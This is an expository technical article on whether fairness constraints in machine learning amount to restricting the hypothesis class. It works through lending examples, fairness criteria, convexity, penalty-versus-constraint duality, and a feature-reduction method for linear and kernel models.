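# Fairness constraints as restrictions on the hypothesis class

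## Inductive bias, prediction error and fairness criteria

A fairness constraint limits how much a machine-learning model's decisions or errors may differ between individuals or groups. Most work on such constraints concerns supervised learning, in which a function is fitted to past cases with known outcomes and applied to new ones. Banks use these functions to decide on loans, courts consult them on bail, and employers use them to screen applicants. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness constraints, along with algorithms that minimize prediction error while satisfying them.

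A lender with records of past borrowers wants to predict who will repay and to approve the same share of applicants in each of two groups. It could let the training algorithm search every model it can represent, with equal approval rates as a constraint on the result. Or it could first remove every model that violates the constraint and then train as usual over the remaining models. Are these two procedures equivalent?

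In theory, fairness constraints seem to restrict the hypothesis class. In a 2017 passage quoted in The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that policymakers who adopt a definition of fairness restrict the decision rules open to them, but usually still have to choose the most useful of several that remain. However, a lender can exclude models in advance only if it can tell which ones violate the fairness criterion, and whether a model approves equal shares of each group depends on who applies. Whether a fairness constraint restricts the hypothesis class therefore depends on the kind of criterion, and the practical value of such a restriction depends on what ordinary training does with a smaller set of models.

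### Three meanings of "bias"

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well, and it is not a flaw in itself. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. They divide it into representational bias, which determines which functions the learner can express, and procedural bias, which guides the search among them.

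Statistical bias, by contrast, is a kind of error. Suppose the lender could train the same algorithm on many different samples of borrowers and average the predictions. Statistical bias is the error in that average, and variance is the error caused by predictions changing from sample to sample. Inductive bias affects both. In a simple case that *How to Shift Bias* works through in an appendix, a learner with the strongest possible inductive bias has the least variance, whether or not that inductive bias is correct. Its statistical bias is as small as possible if the inductive bias is correct and as large as possible if it is wrong. So narrowing the choice of models for the sake of fairness can raise or lower a lender's prediction error, whether or not the rule is ethically justified.

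Journalists who call a lending model biased usually mean that it treats groups differently. A measured difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors is a disparity, which is distinct from statistical bias, and either can occur without the other. If 90% of one group and 60% of another will repay, a perfect predictor approves 90% and 60%, so it has no statistical bias but a disparity of 30 percentage points. A lender that tosses a coin for each applicant has no disparity, but its decisions are unrelated to who will repay. The Gradient cautions that the data can also be misinterpreted. An SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT, but problems arise when a reader takes it to measure something further, such as potential.

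### Why learning needs inductive bias

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the need for inductive bias with an example about bowls of oatmeal, which works equally well with loan applicants. Suppose a lender knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight types of applicant, and an applicant's type fully determines repayment. The lender has seen six of the types, and all six repaid. There are four possibilities for the two unseen types: both repay, both default, only the first repays, or only the second repays. Whatever an algorithm predicts about those two types, it is right about both in one possibility, wrong about both in another, and right about one in the remaining two, so its average error is 1/2. This is true of every algorithm, even one that predicts two defaults after six repayments.

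David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average gives every logically possible world the same weight, which assumes from the start that past cases carry no information about new ones. The results still support the narrower claim that no algorithm whose only input is data succeeds in every situation, so every such algorithm has some inductive bias built in.

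They point out that many standard methods take a second input, a set of candidate functions that the user has to supply and defend. The user of these methods therefore states the inductive bias openly. The lender could put its fairness rule in this second input.

### Hypothesis classes and empirical risk minimization

The set of candidate functions is the hypothesis class, written $\mathcal{H}$. For the lender it might contain every linear scoring rule on income and debt. A loss function $\ell(y, f(x))$ measures how bad it is to predict $f(x)$ when the outcome is $y$. The 0/1 loss counts mistakes, and the squared loss is $(y - f(x))^2$. The risk of a function is its average loss over the whole population $P$ of applicants and outcomes:

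$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big].$$

The lender does not know $P$. It has $n$ past borrowers, so it computes the average loss on those, the empirical risk, and picks the function in the class that makes it smallest:

$$\hat f \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \hat R(f), \qquad \hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

This procedure is empirical risk minimization, which is a form of unconstrained learning when there are no further requirements on $f$. The fair set consists of the members of $\mathcal{H}$ that satisfy a given fairness criterion, exactly or within a tolerance.

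A small class is only one way to supply inductive bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue for a large class combined with a preference for simple functions. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

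$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{K(f)\log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The size of the class does not appear in this bound. A simple function that fits the past borrowers well will probably do well on new ones, however many complicated functions the lender could have picked. Goldblum and colleagues also offer evidence that real learners favor simple functions. They reshaped tables of data on airline delays and other subjects into images, fed them to networks designed for computer vision, and still obtained informative guarantees. They also found that language models favored simple number sequences even before any training. With fairness, the lender can likewise ban models with unequal approval rates or merely penalize the inequality.

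### Two ways to split the error

Write $f_B$ for the Bayes model, the function with the lowest risk among all functions whatever, and $f^*$ for the best function in $\mathcal{H}$. The excess risk of the trained model then splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat f) - R(f_B) = \underbrace{R(f^*) - R(f_B)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error is the price of searching in a restricted class, and no amount of data reduces it. Estimation error is the price of having only $n$ borrowers. As the class grows, approximation error falls or stays put while estimation error tends to rise, because among many candidates some will fit a small sample by luck. (A fairness rule that removes functions from the class can therefore raise the approximation error but never lower it.)

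The bias-variance decomposition starts from a different quantity, the expected risk over all the training samples $D$ that the lender might have drawn. Let $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat f(x)]$ be the average prediction over those samples. For squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[R(\hat f)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_B(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_B(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{bias (squared)}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

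It is tempting to match bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) does so outright, while *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that the pairs are similar but "not the exact same". Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, worked out the exact relation:

$$\text{bias} = \text{approximation error} + \big[R(\bar f) - R(f^*)\big].$$

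They call the bracketed term estimation bias. It is the bias part of the expected estimation error. The rest is variance, which includes any error from an optimizer that fails to find the true minimum.

Estimation bias can be negative, because the average of many models need not belong to the class that each of them came from. Brown and Ali illustrate this with stumps, models that predict one value below a cutoff and another above it. One stump predicts 6.1 below 1.6 and 9 above, and another predicts 7 below 2.1 and 9.8 above. Their average takes three values (6.55, 8 and 9.4), so no single stump can reproduce it, and in this example it fits better than any stump. When Brown and Ali trained regression trees of increasing depth on synthetic data, bias fell to zero after depth six although the approximation error was still positive. A lender therefore cannot conclude from a lack of statistical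 bias that its hypothesis class was rich enough.

The negative case cannot occur under squared loss if the class is convex, that is, if it contains every weighted average of its members. For ordinary least squares, the two decompositions give the same values, since the fitted coefficients are correct on average and the estimation bias is zero. The approximation-estimation split holds for any loss, but the bias-variance formula in this form fails for the 0/1 loss.

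### The fairness criteria

Let $Y=1$ mean that an applicant would repay, $\hat Y=1$ that the lender approves the loan, and $A$ the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires, for all groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b).$$

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender can comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that the rule excludes even a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between groups.

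Their alternatives compare people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates,

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=b),$$

so the lender must approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. Equalized odds adds the same equation with $Y=0$, for equal false positive rates: the lender must also approve the same share of those who would default. A perfect predictor passes both tests. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, see a weakness in exactly this, because if unfair treatment shaped the recorded outcomes, a model that reproduces them perfectly passes too.

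Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose under these rules, using a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They assumed the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of avoiding default. The lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicts worst. These figures may overstate the lost profit. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that in this kind of analysis, aggregate statistics allow an analyst to move the cutoffs on an existing score but not to retrain the score with a rule in mind.

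Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. If $S$ is the predicted probability of repayment, calibration within groups requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$$

for every score $s$ and group $a$. The lender must see to it that, among applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% repay in every group.

Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and it drops groups altogether. For a yes-or-no decision, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the lender approves applicant $x$, and let $d(x,x')$ measure how different two applicants are for the purpose of lending. The requirement, a Lipschitz condition, is

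$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The lender must give similar applicants similar chances. The formula does not refer to a population, but someone has to supply $d$, the measure of how similar two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply it, and they admit that justifying access to such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal.

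### Conflicts between the group criteria

The group criteria generally conflict when base rates differ, that is, when the groups repay at different rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why in one line. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV the share of approved applicants who repay, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot \text{TPR}.$$

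Suppose the lender has a PPV of 95% and a TPR of 80% in both groups. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, the lender approves 38% of the defaulters in the first group and 6% of those in the second. Chouldechova's own example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The base rates in that case were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

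Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. Scores can be calibrated within groups and also have the same average across groups, among repayers and among defaulters, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Green and Hu, who object that a conflict between statistics does not by itself establish a conflict within fairness.

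If base rates differ between groups and a lender requires both demographic parity and equalized odds, the fair set contains only models whose decisions are unrelated to repayment, such as approving everyone or tossing a coin.

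## How a fairness constraint becomes a smaller hypothesis class

A lender can state most fairness criteria as a limit on one number. Let $\phi(f)$ measure how far a model $f$ departs from the criterion, and let $\alpha$ be the largest departure that the lender accepts. For demographic parity, $\phi(f)$ is the size of the gap between the two groups' approval rates, and for equal opportunity it is the gap between their true positive rates. Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, put group and individual criteria alike into this form. The fair set is $\mathcal{H}_{\text{fair}} = \{f \in \mathcal{H} : \phi(f) \le \alpha\}$, and therefore

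$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{H},\ \phi(f)\le\alpha} R(f) \;=\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{fair}}} R(f).$$

The identity holds by definition for every loss function, hypothesis class and criterion, because both sides describe the same search over the same models. A lender that trains under the constraint chooses the same model as a lender that first removes the models that violate it, as long as both measure $\phi$ on the same population.

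The identity becomes useful when someone finds a description of the fair set that lets an ordinary training algorithm search it without computing $\phi$. The simplest case is a rule that the score may not depend on marital status. The lender deletes that column and trains as usual, and every model that training can produce satisfies the rule. Without such a description, the lender still has to check the constraint by computing $\phi$ for each model, so the identity saves no work.

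### When ordinary training finds the best fair model

A good description has to admit only fair models and lead ordinary training to the best of them. The second requirement isn't met automatically, because training programs seldom minimize the number of mistakes directly, which is computationally hard. Instead, they minimize a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. When the class is rich enough to contain the Bayes model, minimizing any of the common surrogates leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of mistakes. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) studied what happens when a fairness or interpretability rule has removed the Bayes model from the class.

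Kitagawa and colleagues' smallest example has three types of case, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which could be loan applicants with low, middling and high savings. The most accurate rule approves types 0 and 2 and rejects type 1. If the lender must approve anyone with more savings than an approved applicant, the most accurate permitted rule approves only type 2. Training with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-yf(x))$ with outcomes coded as $\pm1$, finds this rule, but training with the exponential loss, $e^{-yf(x)}$, approves everyone. They prove that when a constraint limits only who gets approved, the hinge loss is the only surrogate that reliably leads to the best permitted rule.

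Whether training finds the best permitted rule also depends on which set of scores it searches. The set of all scores that produce permitted approvals is hard to search because it is not convex. The non-decreasing scores are a convex subset, and training with hinge loss over them still finds the best permitted rule. In this example, training with hinge loss over the non-decreasing *linear* scores finds a worse rule, even though that set is also convex and can produce every permitted pattern of approvals.

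### The geometry of fair sets

Convexity matters because standard software can reliably minimize a convex loss over a convex set. Whether a fair set is convex depends mostly on whether the fairness criterion concerns scores or decisions.

Take first a requirement that the average score be equal in both groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=b] = 0.$$

The left side is linear in $f$, so if two scores satisfy the equation, their sum and any multiple of either do too. When $\mathcal{H}$ is a vector space, such as all linear scores on income and debt, the fair set is a linear subspace with one dimension fewer (unless every score already satisfied the equation). For linear scores, the coefficient vector must be orthogonal to a fixed vector, which a lender can enforce by transforming the data. If the averages may differ by up to a tolerance $\alpha$, the fair set is a slab,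 the region between two parallel planes, which is still convex. Individual fairness gives one slab for each pair of applicants, and the fair set is the intersection of these slabs, so it is also convex.

Equal approval rates are different, because a lender approves applicants who score above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is zero and each group contains two equally common types of applicant.

| Score | Types in group a | Types in group b | Average scores | Approval rates |
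|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% |
| $g$ | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% |
| $(f+g)/2$ | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 1 and 1 | 100% and 50% |

Both $f$ and $g$ satisfy demographic parity, but their average violates it badly, so the fair set is not convex. The groups also have equal average scores in the last row, so a lender can equalize average scores and still approve the groups at different rates.

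Researchers often make this substitution anyway. Oneto and Chiappa replace the cutoff in the constraint with a linear function, which makes the constraint convex and amounts to matching averages. Another popular substitute is the hinge function. With either substitute, the lender searches a different fair set from the one it was asked to search. Kim and colleagues measured the difference for linear models with two coefficients, using a relaxed form of individual fairness. They marked which points on a 200-by-200 grid of coefficients were fair and which the substitute admitted. The hinge function's set differed more from the true fair set as the tolerance grew. Their own substitute, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 just above the cutoff, stayed close to the true set, but it is not convex. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) describes the opposite error, in which classifiers fail a surrogate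 constraint although their decisions are fair.

Randomization restores convexity without changing the criterion. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) lets the learner choose a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single classifier. The approval rate in each group is then a weighted average of the individual classifiers' rates, so parity becomes a linear condition on the weights. In the table, a lender approves 50% of each group if it tosses a coin to choose between $f$ and $g$, but not if it averages their scores. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions.

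### Distribution-free and distribution-dependent restrictions

A restriction is distribution-free if it can be checked by looking only at the function. For example, a lender can confirm that a score ignores marital status, or never falls as savings rise, without knowing who will apply. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish limits on a model's parameters, which a designer can build directly into the class, from statistical constraints, which cannot be evaluated exactly because they depend on unknown distributions.

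Demographic parity is a distribution-dependent restriction. Kitagawa and colleagues write it as a class of permitted approval sets, and the definition of that class includes the distribution of applicants' characteristics within each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $50,000. In one town, 40% of each group earns that much. In another, 60% of one group and 30% of the other do. The lender's rule belongs to the permitted class in the first town but not in the second.

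Any useful description of the parity fair set has to use information about the population. If a rule approves some type of applicant and rejects another, there is a possible population in which one group consists entirely of people the rule approves and the other entirely of people it rejects. The disparity in that population is 100 percentage points. The only yes-or-no rules that satisfy demographic parity in every population are therefore to approve everyone or to reject everyone.

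The information a lender needs to determine which classifiers satisfy a fairness constraint depends on the criterion. For demographic parity, it needs to know the characteristics of applicants in each group. For equal opportunity, it needs the characteristics of those who *would repay*, but it observes repayment only for people it lent to. In practice, the lender uses a sample in place of the population, so the class it searches is an estimate.

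Individual fairness in its original form is distribution-free once a similarity measure has been supplied, but a relaxed version may not be. One relaxation that Kim and colleagues discuss allows the requirement to fail for a small share of randomly drawn pairs of applicants. Which pairs are common depends on the population, so the set of hypotheses that count as fair under this relaxation does too.

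### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Instead of forbidding disparity, a lender can charge for it. The usual tool is the Lagrangian,

$$L(f,\lambda) = R(f) + \lambda\,\big(\phi(f)-\alpha\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of disparity in units of risk. For a fixed $\lambda$ the lender minimizes $L$ over the whole class. Does this give the same model as the constraint?

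*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the standard result that if the risk and the constraint are convex and a Lagrange multiplier exists at the constrained solution, that solution also minimizes the penalized objective with the multiplier as the weight. If the risk is strictly convex, it is the only minimizer. When the optimal risk varies smoothly with the tolerance $\alpha$, the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal risk would fall if the lender relaxed $\alpha$ slightly. But the lender does not know the multiplier beforehand.

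Without convexity, a correct weight may not exist. Suppose a lender has three models and accepts a disparity of at most 10 percentage points.

| Model | Error | Disparity | Penalized, weight 0.3 | Penalized, weight 0.5 | Penalized, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| V | 16 | 10 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| W | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The constrained solution is V, but V beats U only if the penalty weight exceeds 0.6 and beats W only if the weight is below 0.4, so no weight makes V the penalized solution. With a weight below 0.5 the lender gets U, which breaks the rule, and with a weight above 0.5 it gets W, which is fairer than required and makes more mistakes than necessary. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same failure can happen with a continuum of options. For example, minimizing $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$ on the interval from 0 to $\pi/2$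 has its solution strictly inside the interval, but every penalized version has its minimum at an endpoint.

Minimizing $L(f,\lambda)$ over $f$ for each $\lambda$, then taking the largest of these minima, gives the dual value, which is the best lower bound that penalties can give on the constrained risk. In the example, the dual value is 15, at a weight of 0.5, and the true constrained error is 16, so the duality gap is one point. Randomization closes this gap because a coin toss between U and W would reach an error of 15 and a disparity of 10.

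Chamon and colleagues show that a very flexible model class can nearly close it without a coin. A lender that could use any function at all could apply U to some applicants and W to the rest. If no single type of applicant makes up a noticeable share of the population, it can divide them so finely that both the error and the disparity land exactly on the average of the two models. The attainable combinations of error and disparity then form a convex set even though the individual losses are not convex, and the duality gap is zero. A neural network cannot represent every function, but it may come close. If it can approximate any function in the closed convex hull of its class to within an average error $\nu$, then for a single constraint

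$$0 \le R_{\text{fair}} - R_{\text{dual}} \le (1+\tilde\lambda)\,M\nu.$$

Here $R_{\text{fair}}$ is the lowest risk in the fair set, $R_{\text{dual}}$ is the dual value, $M$ limits how fast the losses change with the prediction, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. The gap is smaller when the model is richer or the constraints are easier to satisfy. A hard cutoff makes the loss jump, so no finite $M$ exists. A lender that wants this guarantee for approval rates therefore has to use a smooth approximation of the cutoff.

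Even when the gap in value is small, the lender may get an unfair model. At a weight of 0.5, the penalized problem has two minimizers, U and W, and one of them breaks the rule. An algorithm that raises the weight after each violation and lowers it when there is slack can switch between them forever. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, saw this in a fairness experiment, where at least one constraint failed on 85% of the later training steps. They also proved that this difficulty shrinks as the model class grows richer. Under their assumptions, every minimizer at the optimal multipliers has constraint values close to those of the best unrestricted fair function, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{\nu}$.

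The experiment used the COMPAS data on reoffending and required predictions to change little when someone's recorded race or gender changed. The last model from training was about as accurate and fair as one drawn at random from many training steps. Constraint violations fell by up to a factor of ten as the model's capacity increased. However, the theorem assumes that the constraints are convex in the model's predictions, which is true of the constraint in this experiment but not of a requirement that approval rates be equal after a cutoff is applied.

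Exact equality needs separate treatment. When a lender tightens a tolerance, the new fair set lies inside the old one. But the set of models with a disparity of exactly one point and the set with a disparity of exactly zero do not overlap, so a small change in the target can move the fair set a long way. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) extended the duality results to this case under stronger assumptions and with an extra term in the bound, which measures how far the parameters have to move to restore equality. They also point out that rewriting "disparity equals zero" as "squared disparity is at most zero" leaves the fair set unchanged but invalidates the existing guarantees, so whether a restriction is tractable can depend on how it is written.

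In the COMPAS experiment, which used a smooth function in place of the cutoff, a tolerance of 0.0001 gave practically the same results as exact parity, while a tolerance of 0.01 left visibly more disparity. For demographic parity, then, a tight tolerance seems to differ little in practice from equality, but it is hard to know how tight the tolerance must be.

### Why a penalty leaves the class as it was

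A penalty and a constraint restrict the learner differently even when they select the same model. A constraint excludes models outside the fair set regardless of the data, whereas a penalty leaves every model in $\mathcal{H}$ available and lets a large enough gain in accuracy outweigh any disparity.

A common penalty, the squared disparity, shows this clearly. Suppose two groups of equal size have repayment rates of 90% and 60%, and the lender fits predicted probabilities by squared loss, with no other limits on the function. Minimizing the risk plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference in average predictions leaves a difference of

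$$\frac{0.3}{1+4\lambda}.$$

A weight of 1 leaves a difference of 6 percentage points between the groups, and a weight of 10 leaves about 0.7. No finite weight gives exact parity. If the groups' repayment rates were further apart, the same weight would leave a larger difference, but a constraint would still keep the difference within the limit the lender chose.

In Bayesian terms, a penalty acts as a prior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, minimizing $\hat R(f) + \lambda\phi(f)$ on $n$ past borrowers finds the most probable function under a prior proportional to $e^{-n\lambda\phi(f)}$. This prior makes unfair functions less plausible but gives none of them zero weight. Like a penalty, a constraint is an inductive bias, but it corresponds to a prior that is zero outside the fair set, so the learner cannot return a function outside that set, however much data it has.

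The choice between a constraint and a penalty also affects accountability. Ramirez and colleagues observe that relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the problem, while lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. They also show that a weight controls the outcome only indirectly. In one experiment on neural network sparsity, finding a weight that met the target took seven complete training runs. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, which have no required level.

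### Writing the fair optimum as a correction

One can instead solve the unconstrained problem first and then calculate how the fairness constraint changes the solution. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* for a lender that can use any function of the applicant's characteristics.

With squared loss the derivation is short. The risk of any $f$ equals the risk of the Bayes model $f_B$ plus the average squared distance between them, so the best fair model is the member of the fair set closest to $f_B$. Many criteria have the form $\mathbb{E}[\kappa f]=0$, where $\kappa$ is a weight that depends on the applicant but not on the model. The fair set is then a subspace, and the closest point is an orthogonal projection:

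$$f^*_{\text{fair}} = f_B - \Theta\,\frac{\kappa}{\mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]}, \qquad \Theta = \mathbb{E}[\kappa f_B].$$

$\Theta$ is the disparity of the unconstrained model. The risk rises by $\Theta^2/\mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]$, so doubling the disparity quadruples the cost of removing it.

For equal average scores, $\kappa$ is one over the group's share of the population, with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. With repayment rates of 90% and 60% and groups of equal size, the lender subtracts 15 percentage points from every prediction in the first group and adds 15 to every prediction in the second. If the first group makes up 80% of applicants, its predictions fall by 6 points and the second group's rise by 24. The smaller group's predictions move more because shifting them by a given amount adds less to the total error. An applicant in that group with a predicted probability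 of 90% would now get 114%, a flaw of squared loss. Nabi and colleagues also solve the problem for cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities. The corrected prediction is then the only root between 0 and 1 of a quadratic equation, but the lender generally has to find the multiplier by trying a grid of values.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) applies the method to causal criteria, which limit the effect of group membership along pathways that someone has judged unacceptable. In one example, a characteristic $x$ is uniform between −2 and 2, the probability of belonging to group 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the average outcome is $0.5+0.2x$, plus 0.75 for group 1. The constraint requires the average effect of group membership on the prediction to be zero. Predicting for everyone as if they belonged to group 0 satisfies the constraint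 but changes predictions by 0.28 in mean square, compared with 0.10 for the optimal correction. The optimal correction lowers predictions for group 1 by 0.15 at $x=2$, where most people belong to that group, and by 1.12 at $x=-2$, where few do. It is accurate on average because its large changes fall on few people, who may not consider that fair.

For classification decisions, *FaiREE* (2022) similarly shows that the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds within given tolerances applies a separate cutoff for each group to the unconstrained probability of the outcome. For regression, *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) also derives the optimum from the first-order conditions of a Lagrangian.

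These formulas let a lender find the best member of the fair set without training on a restricted class. The lender can estimate $f_B$ and the probability of group membership with any standard software, then combine the estimates. In simulations by Nabi and colleagues, the risk approached the constrained optimum as samples grew. When they misspecified the models behind the estimates, the constraint still held well, but the risk no longer reached the optimum. The formulas also assume that any function is permitted. If the lender must use a linear score, the corrected function may not be linear, in which case the lender has to look for the best fair model within the linear class.

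## Linear and kernel models in which the constraint disappears

A lender that uses a linear score can sometimes build a fairness constraint into its data and then train without a constraint. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this for a relaxed version of equal opportunity. In this case, the fairness constraint is exactly equivalent to a smaller hypothesis class that ordinary software can search. However, the relaxed constraint equalizes average scores, not the approval rates that equal opportunity concerns.

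### From equal opportunity to one fewer feature

Code the outcome $y$ as 1 for repayment and −1 for default, and suppose the lender approves applicants whose score $f(x)$ is above zero. Donini and colleagues start from the average loss among repayers in each group $g$,

$$L_g(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x)) \mid y=1, A=g],$$

and require $|L_a(f) - L_b(f)| \le \alpha$. If the loss counts mistakes, $L_g$ is the share of repayers that the lender rejects, and a tolerance of zero gives equal opportunity exactly. This constraint is not convex, so they replace the count of mistakes with a linear loss, $(1 - y f(x))/2$. For a repayer this equals $(1-f(x))/2$, and with zero tolerance the constraint becomes

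$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid y=1, A=a] = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid y=1, A=b].$$

Now let the score be linear, $f(x) = w\cdot x$. The average score of a group's repayers is then $w$ times their average features. If $u$ is the difference between the two groups' average features among repayers, the constraint is

$$w \cdot u = 0.$$

This is one linear equation, so the lender can solve it for one of the weights. It picks the feature $i$ for which $u_i$ is largest in absolute value, which avoids dividing by zero, and gets

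$$w_i = -\sum_{j\ne i} w_j \frac{u_j}{u_i}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w\cdot x = \sum_{j\neq i} w_j\Big(x_j - \frac{u_j}{u_i}x_i\Big).$$

The terms in parentheses are new features, one fewer than before. The lender computes them once and trains on them as usual. Any weights it chooses give a score that satisfies the constraint, and every linear score that satisfies the constraint can be written this way.

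Suppose the features are income, savings and years at the current address, and $u = (2, 1, 0)$. Repayers in group $a$ then average two units more income and one unit more savings than those in group $b$, and the same number of years at their address. The new features are savings minus half of income, and years at the address. If training gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the weight on income has to be −0.4. Relative to repayers in group $b$, those in group $a$ have their average score lowered by 0.8 by their higher incomes and raised by 0.8 by their higher savings.

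Because of the negative weight, an applicant who gets a raise, with nothing else changed, gets a lower score. If the lender also had to ensure that scores never fall as income or savings rise, both weights would have to be zero, and the score would depend only on years at the address.

The training step no longer includes the constraint, but the restriction still depends on the population, because $u$ comes from the lender's past repayers. If the difference between the groups among future repayers is $(2, 1.2, 0)$, the two groups' averages under the same score differ by 0.16.

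Many training methods also penalize large weights, and then the rewriting is not quite exact. A penalty on the sum of squared weights is 0.73 in the new features but 0.89 in the old ones, because the old weights include the −0.4. The lender can avoid this difference by describing the subspace with perpendicular unit-length directions, as Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) do for a related method in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*.

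The same argument covers kernel methods. These fit a linear score in a very large set of features $\phi(x)$, possibly an infinite one, and use the features only through a similarity function, the kernel $\kappa(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. The fitted score has the form $f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,\kappa(x_i,x)$, with one coefficient for each past borrower. The constraint is again a single linear equation,

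$$\sum_i c_i\Big[\underset{j\in a,\;y_j=1}{\text{mean}}\kappa(x_i,x_j)-\underset{j\in b,\;y_j=1}{\text{mean}}\kappa(x_i,x_j)\Big]=0,$$

in which the bracket measures how much more borrower $i$ resembles group $a$'s repayers than group $b$'s. Donini and colleagues add this equation to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained with the hinge loss, and note that standard solvers can handle it.

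### Accuracy and true positive rates on real data

Donini and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, covering heart arrhythmia, reoffending (COMPAS), income (Adult), German credit and drug use. The table compares an ordinary linear SVM with one trained on the reduced features, when group membership is among the inputs. The gap is the difference in actual true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points.

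| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reduced | Gap, ordinary | Gap, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 78% | 79% | 13 | 4 |
| COMPAS | 75% | 76% | 15 | 4 |
| Adult | 80% | 77% | 13 | 1 |
| German credit | 69% | 69% | 11 | 5 |
| Drug | 81% | 79% | 41 | 5 |

Equalizing average scores therefore came close to equalizing true positive rates, and it lowered accuracy by at most three points. On the German credit data, however, the ordinary SVM's gap had a standard deviation of 10 points across repetitions, so the improvement is uncertain. The experiments also included only datasets on which the ordinary SVM had a gap above 10 points, so the results cover only cases with a large gap to remove.

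On the drug data, the reduced model's gap was 10 points without group membership among the inputs and 5 points with it, at the same accuracy. A model that has group membership as an input can use it to offset differences in the other features.

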